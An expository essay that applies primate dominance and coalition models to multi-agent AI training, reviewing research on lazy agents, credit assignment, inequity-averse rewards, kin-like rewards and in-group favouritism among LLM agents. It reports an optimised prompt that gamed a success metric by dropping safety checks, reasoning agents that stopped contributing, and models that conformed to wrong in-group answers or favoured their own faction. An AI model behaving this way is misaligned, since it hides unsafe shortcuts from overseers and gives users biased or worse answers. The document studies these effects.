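One way to apply the model to a group of AI agents is to guarantee every agent some computing time and let them compete only for the rest. Spreading the rest over several ranks should help too. Nobody seems to have tested either idea, and an important difference is that the animals in the model, unlike most AI agents, pass on their traits by breeding.

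### What corresponds to reproduction in training

The closest match to reproductive skew is *population-based training*, in which developers train many networks in parallel and periodically replace the weakest with slightly altered copies of the strongest. The skew is mild if the top fifth replaces the bottom fifth, and extreme if one network replaces all the others. Networks that work on separate tasks can't lower each other's scores, but if the scores come from games between the networks, copying favours whatever behaviour wins those games, including keeping others away from a resource.

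In Chicken, copying the best individuals does the group little good. In a large population of networks that each always press or always yield, and that meet in random pairs, pressers score better than yielders when they make up less than 5/13 of the population and worse when they make up more. Copying high scorers therefore moves the share of pressers towards 5/13, where some pairs still collide because both press, and the average score is −0.77. If the developer scored and copied whole pairs instead, pairs with settled roles, one presser and one yielder, would spread, because they earn 3 points together, while two yielders earn 0 and two pressers earn −20.

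Most training neither copies nor deletes agents, so a network that keeps losing stays in the group and learns to yield, whereas an animal that never breeds doesn't pass on its temperament. What the agents learn then depends on *credit assignment*, the rule that decides how much of a result the algorithm attributes to each agent, and so whose behaviour it strengthens.

In teams of LLM agents, how tasks are assigned also affects credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that credit must also pass through roles, messages and the decisions of an *orchestrator*, an agent that starts other agents and gives them work. A role that the orchestrator seldom uses gets few chances to earn reward, so training improves it slowly, and the orchestrator then has even less reason to use it.

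### Lazy agents

A developer can remove skew in rewards by giving every agent the team's total reward, but equal rewards do not guarantee equal contributions. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes a "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent learns something useful and the other stops learning because its experiments hinder the first.

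Their example is a football team of two players who are both rewarded for the team's goals. Say one player scores with 30% of its shots and the other with 10%. Each time the weaker player takes a shot that its partner could have taken, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average, so the weaker player learns not to shoot. It then never gets the practice that might have made it the better scorer. This resembles a loser effect, although neither player has beaten the other.

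When agents each learn separately from a shared team reward, a player may also be rewarded for a goal it did not help score and could not see, and learn to repeat whatever it was doing at the time.

Sunehag and colleagues' solution was *value decomposition*. Each agent's network estimates the value of that agent's action from what the agent has seen, and the algorithm adds the estimates to predict the team's reward. It then uses the error in the total to correct all the networks. Over time, each network learns which part of the reward its agent's actions explain. In two-player maze games, this worked much better than training the pair as a single unit or each agent separately on the team reward. It worked best when the agents also shared parameters, knew their roles and could exchange information.

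### Laziness in language models

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found laziness even in language models that take turns, though turn-taking might be expected to prevent it because a useless contribution leaves the next agent with less to work with. The paper studied ReMA, in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the reasoning. Both run on the same model with different instructions, and the only reward is for the final answer.

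As training went on, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or just repeated the planner's words. To measure its influence, the researchers hid each of its messages from the model and checked how much the prediction of the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero while the planner's grew. Training slightly lowered the system's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6%.

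Zhang and colleagues blame the way the training formula divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If one conversation reaches the right answer in four turns and another in eight, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Lazy conversations were shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them. They add that short conversations also get a smaller penalty for a wrong answer, but their formula implies the reverse, because dividing by four leaves a larger penalty per turn than dividing by eight. The explanation therefore works only for right answers, and the division is unlikely to be the whole cause.

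Their experiments support this, since removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. They therefore added a reward for messages that influence what comes next, averaged over similar messages from different conversations. They also let the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, and rewarded it when doing so made a right answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

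| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Two agents, all three changes | 58.4% | 62.5% |

Two agents did worse than one with ReMA, but better with the three changes. On the benchmark of olympiad problems, the smaller model scored 52.3% with all three changes, 47.9% when the researchers kept the division by turns, 45.3% without the reward for influence and 50.6% without restarts. Rewarding influence is risky because a misleading message can be very influential, so the reward for the final answer has to counteract that.

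### Paying agents for what they contribute

A more direct remedy is to estimate how the team would have done if an agent had acted differently. This is hard in most settings because an earlier situation can't be restored and replayed. But a team of LLM agents works through a written record, so *The Trace Is the State* (2026) estimates a message's value by returning to the point where an agent wrote it, substituting alternatives and running the team again.

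*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested such *counterfactual credit* with one agent that thinks and another that solves. It beat a shared reward on some mathematics benchmarks but did worse on others. Each test was run only once, so small differences may be chance.

Counterfactual credit can also undervalue agents that back each other up. If two agents can each independently solve 60% of problems, together they solve 84%. Removing either one lowers the success rate by 24 points, so the two receive credit for only 48 of the 84 points. When abilities differ, credit for contribution gives the stronger agent a larger reward, and it reduces laziness by bringing back some of the skew that a shared reward removed.

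Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured how large a share of the reward an agent needs before it will make an effort for the team, using models whose parameters stayed fixed. In the game, an agent can answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give that up and pay a fee to check a hidden danger that threatens its partner. In the controlled version, checking guarantees the team's success, which is worth 1 point in total. Malenfant varied the fee and how the two agents divided that point.

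With a fee of 0.10, checking reduces the agent's reward by 0.45 points in total, so the agent benefits only if it receives more than 45% of the team's point. An equal split gives it enough, but if the partner takes 60%, the agent does better by not checking, and the pair misses a net gain of 0.55. This threshold resembles Vehrencamp's, except that the subordinate cannot leave, so it withdraws its effort instead.

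Three models behaved almost exactly as this calculation predicts. Across nine fees, the share at which they switched to checking differed from the predicted share by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Fable 5 understood the payoffs perfectly but checked in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. It was less generous in the complete game, which had no scripted partner, where it checked in only about 27% of cases and its teams never succeeded.

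Rewarding only success can hide a lack of checking. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the prompts of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100% while checking fell from 51% to almost nothing. The model was relying on the fact that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one, and when Malenfant removed that pattern, success dropped to 12.5%. A second method, CREDIT, replayed each situation with different hidden dangers and rewarded a check only if it improved the result every time. With CREDIT, Muse and Opus kept checking and still succeeded when the pattern changed.

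### A shared reward that worked

Agents that share a reward do not always become lazy. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. Every agent gets the same credit for the organisation's result, with no estimate of what each contributed. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. On a set of advanced olympiad proofs, the trained model scored 39.0% with eight specialists and 23.8% alone. The share of team runs in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

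All the agents run on the same parameters, which Zarov and colleagues compare to a gene pool. Success in any role strengthens the network that every role uses, so no agent can outbreed another. But shared parameters cannot explain the absence of laziness, because ReMA's two agents shared theirs as well. The deadline is a likelier reason, since the organisations kept only the reward they had earned when time ran out, and an idle specialist reduced it. The penalty for CEOs that hired fewer specialists than they could and the large batches of runs used in training may also have helped. The study did not test these features separately.

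Training on a shared reward also did not make the model generous in general. In a separate game where agents could contribute to a fund that benefited everyone, they gave 81% of their money halfway through training, 31% at step 150 and about half at the end. When agents could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout.

### Rewards that penalise inequality

Instead of changing how a team divides its reward, developers can make each agent's reward depend on how it compares with the others. The usual formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people turn down unfair offers. In a group of N, agent i receives

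Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is each agent's ordinary reward and the sums run over the other members. The number α is the strength of the agent's dislike of being behind, loosely "envy", and β is its dislike of being ahead, or "guilt".

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave these preferences to learning agents in groups of five. Because rewards rarely arrive at the same moment, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean the water supply. Guilt helped in this game if enough agents had it, but envy did not. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick a patch bare. Envy helped more in this game, even when only one agent in five had it, because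 the envious agent used a beam to fine the greedy ones.

In 2020, Kevin McKee and colleagues tried a related preference called *social value orientation*, which sets a target balance between an agent's own reward and the average reward of the others. They found that agents trained in groups with mixed orientations learned more widely useful behaviour than agents trained in uniform groups.

### Envy and guilt in Chicken

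Chicken shows why the two halves of the formula have such different effects. When one agent presses and the other yields, the first gets 5 and the second gets −2, a gap of 7 points. A dominant agent with guilt β therefore values pressing at 5 − 7β. Yielding too would give both agents 0, so it stops pressing when β exceeds 5/7, about 0.71.

A subordinate with envy α values yielding at −2 − 7α. If it also presses, both agents get −10, and envy subtracts nothing because their payoffs are equal. The subordinate therefore prefers fighting to yielding when α exceeds 8/7, or about 1.14.

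The table shows the stable outcomes when both agents have the same preferences. The last column counts ordinary points, without the penalties for inequality.

| What both agents care about | Stable outcome | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Their own points only | One presses, one yields | 3 |
| Their own and the other's points equally | One presses, one yields | 3 |
| Own points, with β above 5/7 | Both yield | 0 |
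| Own points, with α above 8/7 | Both press | −20 |
| Own points, with both above | Both yield or both press | 0 or −20 |

Guilt removes the dominance relationship, but the agents also lose the 3 points it earned. Envy replaces the relationship with constant collisions. Benevolence leaves it in place, because pressing against a yielding opponent raises the total, so even an agent that cares equally about both agents' rewards has no reason to stop. Agents also have no reason to stop if they share the average of their rewards, the "utilitarian" arrangement that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses as a comparison. They would then split the 3 points equally, although the same agent might still yield every time.

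Changing only one agent can reverse the ranks. If the dominant becomes guilty and starts yielding, a selfish subordinate will learn to press against it. A selfish dominant will likewise learn to yield if the subordinate becomes envious and starts pressing.

The thresholds also depend on whether an agent's gain comes at the other's expense. An agent that earns one more point without affecting its partner widens the gap by one point, so guilt stops it only when β exceeds 1. In Chicken, pressing earns the agent 5 points and takes 2 from its partner. This widens the gap by 7, so a β above 5/7 (about 0.71) is enough to stop it. A β between 0.71 and 1 would therefore stop an agent from pressing while still letting it outproduce its partner.

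### What happens in richer games

The outcomes in the table have close counterparts in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, where Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained agents with several social preferences in versions of Cleanup and Harvest. Some agents could see the others' true rewards. The rest had to estimate those rewards by calculating what they would have earned in the other agent's place.

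In Cleanup, strong guilt based on true rewards made agents stop eating, which is the equivalent of both yielding. An agent that had just eaten an apple looked far ahead of one that was cleaning, even though apples would soon grow for the cleaner. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards either almost stopped picking apples or fired at each other. Each hit took 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter, and the group's total fell to −1,935. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy helped in their version of Harvest, so its effect must depend on details such as group size, penalties and the learning algorithm.

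Benevolent agents that saw true rewards produced the most in Cleanup, about 1,530 apples among five agents, but they divided into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate nothing. Inequity-averse agents that estimated both past and future rewards produced about 12% less, but each ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, so the poorest agent was much better off. Greater equality reduced the group's output in Cleanup but did not ruin it, whereas guilt does in Chicken, because agents in Cleanup could share the cleaning during the game.

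Inequity aversion stopped working when agents could see only part of the map, because they reacted to reward gaps that did not exist. Equal rewards may also be the wrong aim when agents differ in what they can do or need, a case that *Fairness over Equality* (2026) addresses. When Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents, those two ate about as many as the other three and so earned about twice the reward.

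The period over which agents compare rewards matters too. In a third game, some agents must pull a lever and lose 1 point so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. Every group that learned to escape left the same agents at the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues then gave some groups a running record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes. Those groups shared the losses more widely, but earned only about a quarter of the best possible total, because the agents had no signal showing whose turn it was.

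## Kinship, copies and favouritism between AI agents

A young female baboon's rank depends more on her mother's rank than on her own strength. According to the Amboseli Baboon Research Project's *Social lives*, she usually ranks above the daughters of every female her mother outranks, regardless of their age and size. Young males get no such help from their mothers' rank and dominate anyone smaller.

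Inherited rank puts whole families above others. *The rhesus macaque as a success story of the Anthropocene* explains that a female rhesus macaque's rank depends first on her mother's line and then on age, with younger sisters above older ones. Suppose female A outranks female B and each has two daughters. The order is then A, A's younger daughter, A's older daughter, B, B's younger daughter, B's older daughter, so even A's lowest-ranked daughter outranks B.

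Daughters get this rank mainly through social support, not through genes for size or strength. *Maternal Inheritance of Rank* describes how mothers step into their infants' disputes, which probably helps each daughter gain a rank among her peers that matches her mother's. Later she challenges older females from lower-ranking families, and overtakes them if her mother or other female relatives back her. Through the winner effect, help in a few early fights could affect a female's rank for years.

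*Mothers Make a Difference* studied 55 rhesus mothers and their young, and all but two of the young reached the rank predicted by their mother's rank and their birth order. The match is looser over a longer period. *Sex Differences in Rhesus Monkeys’ Digit Ratio (2D:4D Ratio)* found that 58% of adult females held the same rank their mothers had held when the daughters were born.

Family ranks can last for many generations, and their effects accumulate. Spotted hyenas inherit rank in a similar way. *The legacy of privilege* traced the ancestors of 2,743 hyenas and found that high-ranking mothers' descendants increased more through the female line than through the male line.

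### Hamilton's rule and recognising relatives

Helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper, but it can be risky. In 1964, the biologist William Hamilton worked out when the benefit outweighs the cost. A gene for helping can spread if

r × b > c,

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the animal it helps, and r is their relatedness. In primates, r is 0.5 for a mother and daughter and 0.25 for sisters who share only a mother. If backing a relative costs 1 unit and gains her 3, selection favours helping a daughter (0.5 × 3 = 1.5) but not a half-sister (0.75).

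Hamilton's rule also favours helping relatives only when they are nearby to help. According to *Postdispersal nepotism in male long‐tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis)*, this is the traditional explanation for why lasting alliances are more common among female primates, which often stay with their relatives, than among males. A mother is equally related to all her daughters, so the rule can explain why the youngest ranks highest among her sisters only if help benefits her more or costs the mother less.

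An animal needs some way to recognise its relatives in order to favour them. Daughters of the same mother may know each other from growing up around her. Half-sisters with the same father grow up with different mothers, but *Paternal Relatedness Predicts the Strength of Social Bonds among Female Rhesus Macaques* found that they also form stronger bonds with each other than unrelated females do. They may recognise each other by similar age or by resemblance. Kinship through the mother generally matters more, according to *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons*.

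### What could count as kinship among AI agents

Monkeys that are close relatives share genes, gain from each other's offspring and usually recognise one another. An operator can give AI agents a counterpart to any one of these without the others. Two agents may run on identical weights (the numbers inside the model), receive a reward that counts each other's success, or have prompts that give them the same label, such as a model name or a team. For example, copies of one model may work for rival companies, and agents built on different models may share a reward.

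Identical weights give agents similar habits but no reason to help each other. In the game of Chicken, identical weights can even be a handicap, because two copies that see the same prompt and always choose the action they rate highest will both press or both yield.

### Rewarding agents for their relatives' success

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, built kinship into the reward. Each agent gets a string of made-up genes, and its relatedness h to another agent is the fraction of positions where their genes match. Agent i then learns from the *inclusive reward*

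rᵢ* = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j) × rⱼ,

where r is each agent's ordinary reward and the sum runs over the other agents.

They tested it in a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent that cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. Under the inclusive reward, an agent gains by cooperating when h × b is greater than c, which is Hamilton's rule. The group had 64 agents, one for each possible string of six genes with two variants each. An agent could tell its partners apart but could not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with partners whose relatedness exceeded c/b and to defect against the rest. With ordinary rewards, they all defected.

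Hamilton's rule follows from the reward formula, so the match does not independently confirm the rule. The experiment does show that simple learners can discover from rewards alone which agents are worth helping. In a second experiment, agents could not tell opponents apart, but they mostly met members of their own community, who had the same genes. Cooperation still rose with the inclusive reward, and it rose more when the communities were more isolated.

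Kin favouritism can also appear without any reward for it. In *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024) simulated up to 2,500 agents that wandered over a grid, ate plants and reproduced. The agents did not learn during their lives, but each newborn received a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network. An agent could give some of its energy to a neighbour, though giving did nothing for its own survival. It could see which neighbours were infants and which were its own offspring.

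The researchers made life harder for infants in some runs, for instance by letting them get less energy from each plant. In runs where being fed extended infants' lives more, agents fed others more and gave a larger share of the food to their own offspring. The size of this benefit explained about a quarter of the variation in the amount of feeding, on a logarithmic scale. The pattern weakened when agents could no longer recognise their offspring, and weakened more when newborns appeared at random places instead of next to their parents.

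Animals that stay close to their relatives can direct much of their help to kin without having to recognise them. Similarly, if copies of a network mostly play with each other during population-based training, the process may favour networks that help any nearby agent.

### Chicken between relatives

Neither experiment measured rank, but the game of Chicken shows how kinship could affect it. Suppose each agent adds h times its opponent's points to its own. When one presses and the other yields, the outcome is worth 5 − 2h to the dominant agent and −2 + 5h to the subordinate. The last column below shows how often the two collide at the symmetric equilibrium, before they have settled who yields.

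| Relatedness (h) | Worth to the dominant | Worth to the subordinate | Collisions before roles settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −2 | 15% |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | −0.75 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1% |

One agent presses and the other yields, as with the benevolent agents described earlier, but relatedness changes how the subordinate values its role. When it yields, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 5, so by Hamilton's rule it benefits from the arrangement if their relatedness, h, is above 2/5. A daughter (h = 0.5) would therefore keep playing even if she could sit out.

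At full relatedness, both agents value the unequal outcome at their joint payoff of 3, so neither cares who presses and the subordinate yields willingly. Kinship can remove the conflict without removing the inequality. If the points stand for computing time that two users need, one user's work may always wait, even though the agents never fight over the time. The operator could make the agents take turns and they wouldn't resist, but they have no reason of their own to start.

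Relatedness creates factions when it is uneven. Say a third agent can spend 1 point to make A's opponent back down, so that A presses and gets 5 instead of yielding and getting −2. A gains 7 points and the opponent loses 7. A helper equally related to both has no reason to interfere, because the gain and the loss cancel. If it has a relatedness of 0.5 to A and 0 to the opponent, it gains 3.5 for its 1 point. In general, it helps when

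7 × (its relatedness to A − its relatedness to the opponent) > 1.

If all members of a group are equally related, they should therefore have no reason to favour some members over others as kin, however closely related they are. Monkeys in a group made up of several families often favour their own family, and AI agents might similarly favour their own team if developers reward each team separately.

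Factions need not have clear borders. In Rosseau and colleagues' group of 64, the agent with genes 111000 shares half its genes with 111111 and half with 000000, which share none with each other. When the cost of cooperating is less than half the benefit, 111000 and each of the other two cooperate, while the other two defect against each other.

### Following agents with the same label

In the experiments so far, agents had a reason to favour their relatives. Language models also favour agents that share only a label with them. This can affect which agents most influence a group's answer.

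Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, along with the same wrong answer from seven peers. Without group labels, the models abandoned their own answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The table shows the results when the prompt assigned the model and its peers to groups.

| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
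|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Labels reduced outsiders' influence more than they raised insiders', except with humans. Telling agents that their peers belonged to the same model family had no statistically clear effect, mainly because of one small model, Llama-3.2-3B. The effects were also modest compared with those in people. In a 1990 experiment, people conformed 32% of the time without groups, 58% with their own group and 8% with the other group. Because the majority was always wrong, ignoring outsiders looked like good judgement here, but it would do harm when the outsiders were right.

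When a lone peer from the other group gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time on average, compared with 16.7% when nobody dissented. Reasoning step by step before answering removed most of these effects, reducing conformity to 8.1% with the model's own group and 5.6% with the other. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar weakness in agents with personas.

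### Factions by model name

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether labels split a group that needs to agree. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, in a game called Leader Election. Each round, every agent voted for a leader and messaged two peers of its choice. The group succeeded if one candidate won at least 75% of the votes. In a second game, the agents voted one another out. No agent gained from its own family's success.

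The researchers looked for clusters of agents that tended to adopt each other's votes, and scored how closely the clusters matched the labels, from about 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Scores were 0.02 to 0.08 without labels and 0.24 to 0.76 with true family names. When the researchers shuffled the names, so that a Qwen agent might appear as Gemma, the clusters matched the false names. Colour labels such as teal and coral also split the groups.

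Each family consisted of copies of one model, so the unlabelled groups also tested the effect of identical weights. Even without labels, the models predicted messages from their own copies slightly better than other messages, but this was not enough to produce factions.

The factions hurt the groups' performance. Across the cooperative tasks, labelled groups needed 30% more rounds and 55% more text to decide, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. When groups of 9 or 12 had to elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question counted for everyone, labels reduced the number of correct answers by about a tenth.

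### Stakes, norms and reputation

How much an agent favours its group depends on whether it has to give up something of its own when it gives to others. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents in two arbitrary groups divide points between other agents. The agents favoured their own group, except when the prompt described the other group as human. But they could not keep any points, so they gave up nothing by being generous.

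*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) compared free and costly giving in 15 OpenAI models and repeated the main tests with three Claude models. Eight agents in two arbitrary groups divided points over ten rounds. Each agent then divided 10 points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen measured favouritism as how many more points the agent gave to the member of its own group.

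When giving was free, the group label alone produced 6.2 points of favouritism in GPT-4.1-mini, and the history of ten rounds added only 0.4. When agents could keep points, the label's effect fell to 1.8 and history added 3.8. Most other models changed in the same direction. Experiments with free giving may therefore overstate the effect of the label alone and understate the effect of what agents learn from each other.

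To find out what the agents learn, Chen replaced the real history with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split evenly; and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other. In the history for the table's last column, each group favoured itself, but the insider the agent could choose had been stingy to it and the outsider had been generous.

| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Even splits | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
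|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

Most models copied whatever their group had done, even when the group had favoured the other side. When an individual's record conflicted with their group membership, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models went by the record, and the four smallest went by group membership. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards insiders.

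This makes favouritism partly self-fulfilling. With a real history, GPT-6 Astra agents almost never took sides, because they split evenly from the start and so had no favouritism to copy. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each was estimated from about eight societies. Rewording the prompt also removed the history effect in some of the weaker models.

### Does favouritism produce a hierarchy?

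No published experiment seems to show that favouritism between AI agents produces a lasting hierarchy, in which members of one group consistently outrank members of another. The closest evidence on whether favouritism lasts comes from *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents* (Lee, 2026). Twenty agents in two groups complimented, criticised or cooperated with random partners for 500 turns, and each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1. The six small models showed no bias when group labels were hidden, but when labels were visible, agents trusted their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model, and the gap was still growing at the end.

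Part of this growth comes from the rules, because friendly actions raised trust automatically and agents saw their trust scores before acting. More importantly, both groups had ten members and each favoured its own, so neither became dominant. Lee also tested whether scarcity increases favouritism by limiting how often agents could cooperate, and found that it did not. But each agent had its own allowance that no other agent could take, so the test did not create the contest competition that the socioecological model links to nepotism.

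Equal favouritism can produce unequal results when groups differ in size. Suppose six Kappas and three Tilons each give 2 points to every other member of their own group and 1 point to each member of the other group. Each Kappa then receives 13 points and each Tilon receives 10.

When Chen gave three groups of agents different starting wealth, the poorest group gained more than the richest over ten rounds with 11 of the 15 models, though giving cost the agents nothing in those rounds. When agents couldn't see everyone's wealth, they stopped redistributing and favoured their own group more. Poor agents also seldom moved to a richer group when moving was free, so being free to leave may protect AI subordinates less than Vehrencamp's model of reproductive skew implies.

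Ranked groups may be more likely to arise from a manager that assigns tasks than from favouritism among members. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* reports that language models assigned very different tasks to artificial groups of equal ability. The models explored too little, so early results affected how they treated a whole group. This resembles a winner-loser effect in which one member's luck changes the prospects of everyone in its group. Rewarding the models for exploring reduced the problem most reliably.

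### Hiding the labels

Withholding labels is a simple remedy, and Del Giudice and colleagues' results support it. Factions formed in all 24 of their experiments with true or shuffled family names and in none of the 12 without labels. Limiting which labels agents see helps only partly. When Lee showed each agent only its own label and its current partner's, between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model.

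Hiding labels also works less well once agents have a history together. In Chen's study, agents that remembered which group each named individual belonged to kept favouring their own group after the labels disappeared. Giving the candidates new names reduced favouritism to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. But new names also erase individual reputations, which the stronger models would otherwise use to reward a generous outsider. Leaving labels out from the start is therefore better than removing them later.

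Agents sometimes need to know what other agents can do. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing them only the abilities that matter for the task, while the orchestrator keeps the model names for assigning work and tracing errors. But if every copy of a model has the same description, that description is still a shared label, and colours were enough to split the groups.

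## Coalitions that enforce rank and coalitions that reduce it

Animals also side with non-relatives, and the effect on the hierarchy depends on whom they attack. A *coalition* is two or more individuals acting together against another. In a *conservative* coalition, all the members rank above the target, so the attack keeps the target in its lower rank. A coalition is *revolutionary* if all its members rank below the target, and *bridging* if the target ranks between them.

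A *levelling coalition* reduces what higher-ranking individuals can take. For example, two low-ranking males might drive a dominant male away from a fertile female without rising in rank themselves. A successful revolution does not necessarily make a group more equal. If the second- and third-ranking males overthrow the first, the new top male may take just as much as the old one.

Ihara (2024), in *Models of animal coalitions and their implications for human evolution*, brought together 19 sets of records on coalitions among male primates. Conservative coalitions were the most common type in 11 sets, revolutionary ones in five and bridging ones in three. These eight sets give an idea of the range:

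| Males | Coalitions | Conservative | Bridging | Revolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan macaques | 38 | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| Assamese macaques | 99 | 71% | 24% | 5% |
| Crested macaques | 128 | 69% | 19% | 13% |
| Bonnet macaques | 1,188 | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Barbary macaques (one set) | 82 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Barbary macaques (another set) | 90 | 9% | 32% | 58% |
| Vervet monkeys | 62 | 24% | 31% | 45% |
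| Chimpanzees | 13 | 8% | 31% | 62% |

The percentages do not follow the grades of social style. Male crested macaques, which are in the most tolerant grade, ganged up on subordinates about as often as male Assamese macaques, which are in grade 2. Most of the evidence on tolerance described earlier came from females, and males of the same species may behave differently. The figures for Barbary macaques vary so much between sets of records that a group's circumstances, or the observers' methods, must also matter.

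### Strong enough to win, and worth it for every member

A revolt succeeds only if its members are strong enough to beat the target, and they have reason to join only if each gains more than the fight costs. Sagar Pandit and Carel van Schaik built a model on these two conditions, *feasibility* and *profitability*, in 2003. Van Schaik, Pandit and Vogel (2004), in *A model for within-group coalitionary aggression among males*, extended it to coalitions that change ranks. The males compete for a fixed number of fertilisations, and each gets a fraction 1 − β of what the male above him gets. In a group of N, the male of rank d therefore has the share

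β(1 − β)ᵈ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − β)ᴺ).

The number β measures despotism, from near 0 when all males get similar shares to near 1 when the top male gets almost everything. A male's share also measures his strength in the model, so a coalition can win if its members' combined share, minus what they lose by taking part, is larger than the target's.

Take a group of five in which joining a coalition costs each member 3% of the group's fertilisations:

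| β | Top male's share | Second and third males together | Third male's gain from rising one rank | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 42% | 2 points | Levelling |
| 0.3 | 36% | 43% | 8 points | The second and third overthrow the first |
| 0.6 | 61% | 34% | 15 points | No revolt can win |

When β is 0.6, even all four subordinates together have only 39%, too little to beat the top male. When β is 0.1, any two males could beat him, but a male who rises one rank gains less than the 3 points he loses in doing so. Males can still benefit from levelling. If the two lowest males took 10 points' worth of the top male's fertilisations and split them equally, each would gain 5 points and lose 3.

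Under the model, levelling should therefore occur where inequality is already mild, and revolts should not occur where it is greatest. This prediction depends heavily on measuring a male's strength by his share of fertilisations, but a male with 61% of them might not be able to hold off four others at once. Van Schaik and colleagues chose shares because paternity tests can measure them, and argue that they track fighting ability when rank brings modest benefits. The assumption is therefore least secure in the most despotic groups.

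Neumann, Kulik and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal dynamics and fitness consequences of coalition formation in male primates*, recorded the 128 coalitions of wild crested macaques in the first table. None were levelling. The 16 revolutionary coalitions affected later rank the most, leaving members higher than expected and targets lower. The effects of coalitions peaked 10 to 30 days after the attack and faded over about four months. Members of conservative coalitions also did slightly better than their targets, although the Pandit–van Schaik model assumes that attacking a subordinate brings no direct benefit. Neumann and colleagues counted only attacks that made the target leave, so we can't tell from their data how often revolts fail.

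### Why the weak usually join the strong

Ihara's model explains why the weakest animal so often helps the strongest. In one example, three animals have strengths of 3, 2.5 and 2. Two fight, and the third can help either one or stay out. A lone fighter's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength on both sides. Two allies' combined strength is the sum of their strengths multiplied by a *synergy* factor, which is 2 here because they coordinate well.

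Suppose the two stronger players are fighting. If the weakest helps the strongest, they win with probability 10/(10 + 2.5) = 0.80. If it helps the middle player, they win with probability 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. What the weakest earns also depends on how allies divide the benefit of winning, b, and on the cost of losing, c, which each loser pays in full:

| | Weakest helps the strongest | Weakest helps the middle player |
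|---|---|---|
| Each winner gets the full benefit (Model 1) | 0.80b − 0.20c | 0.75b − 0.25c |
| Winners divide the benefit by strength (Model 3) | 0.32b − 0.20c | 0.33b − 0.25c |

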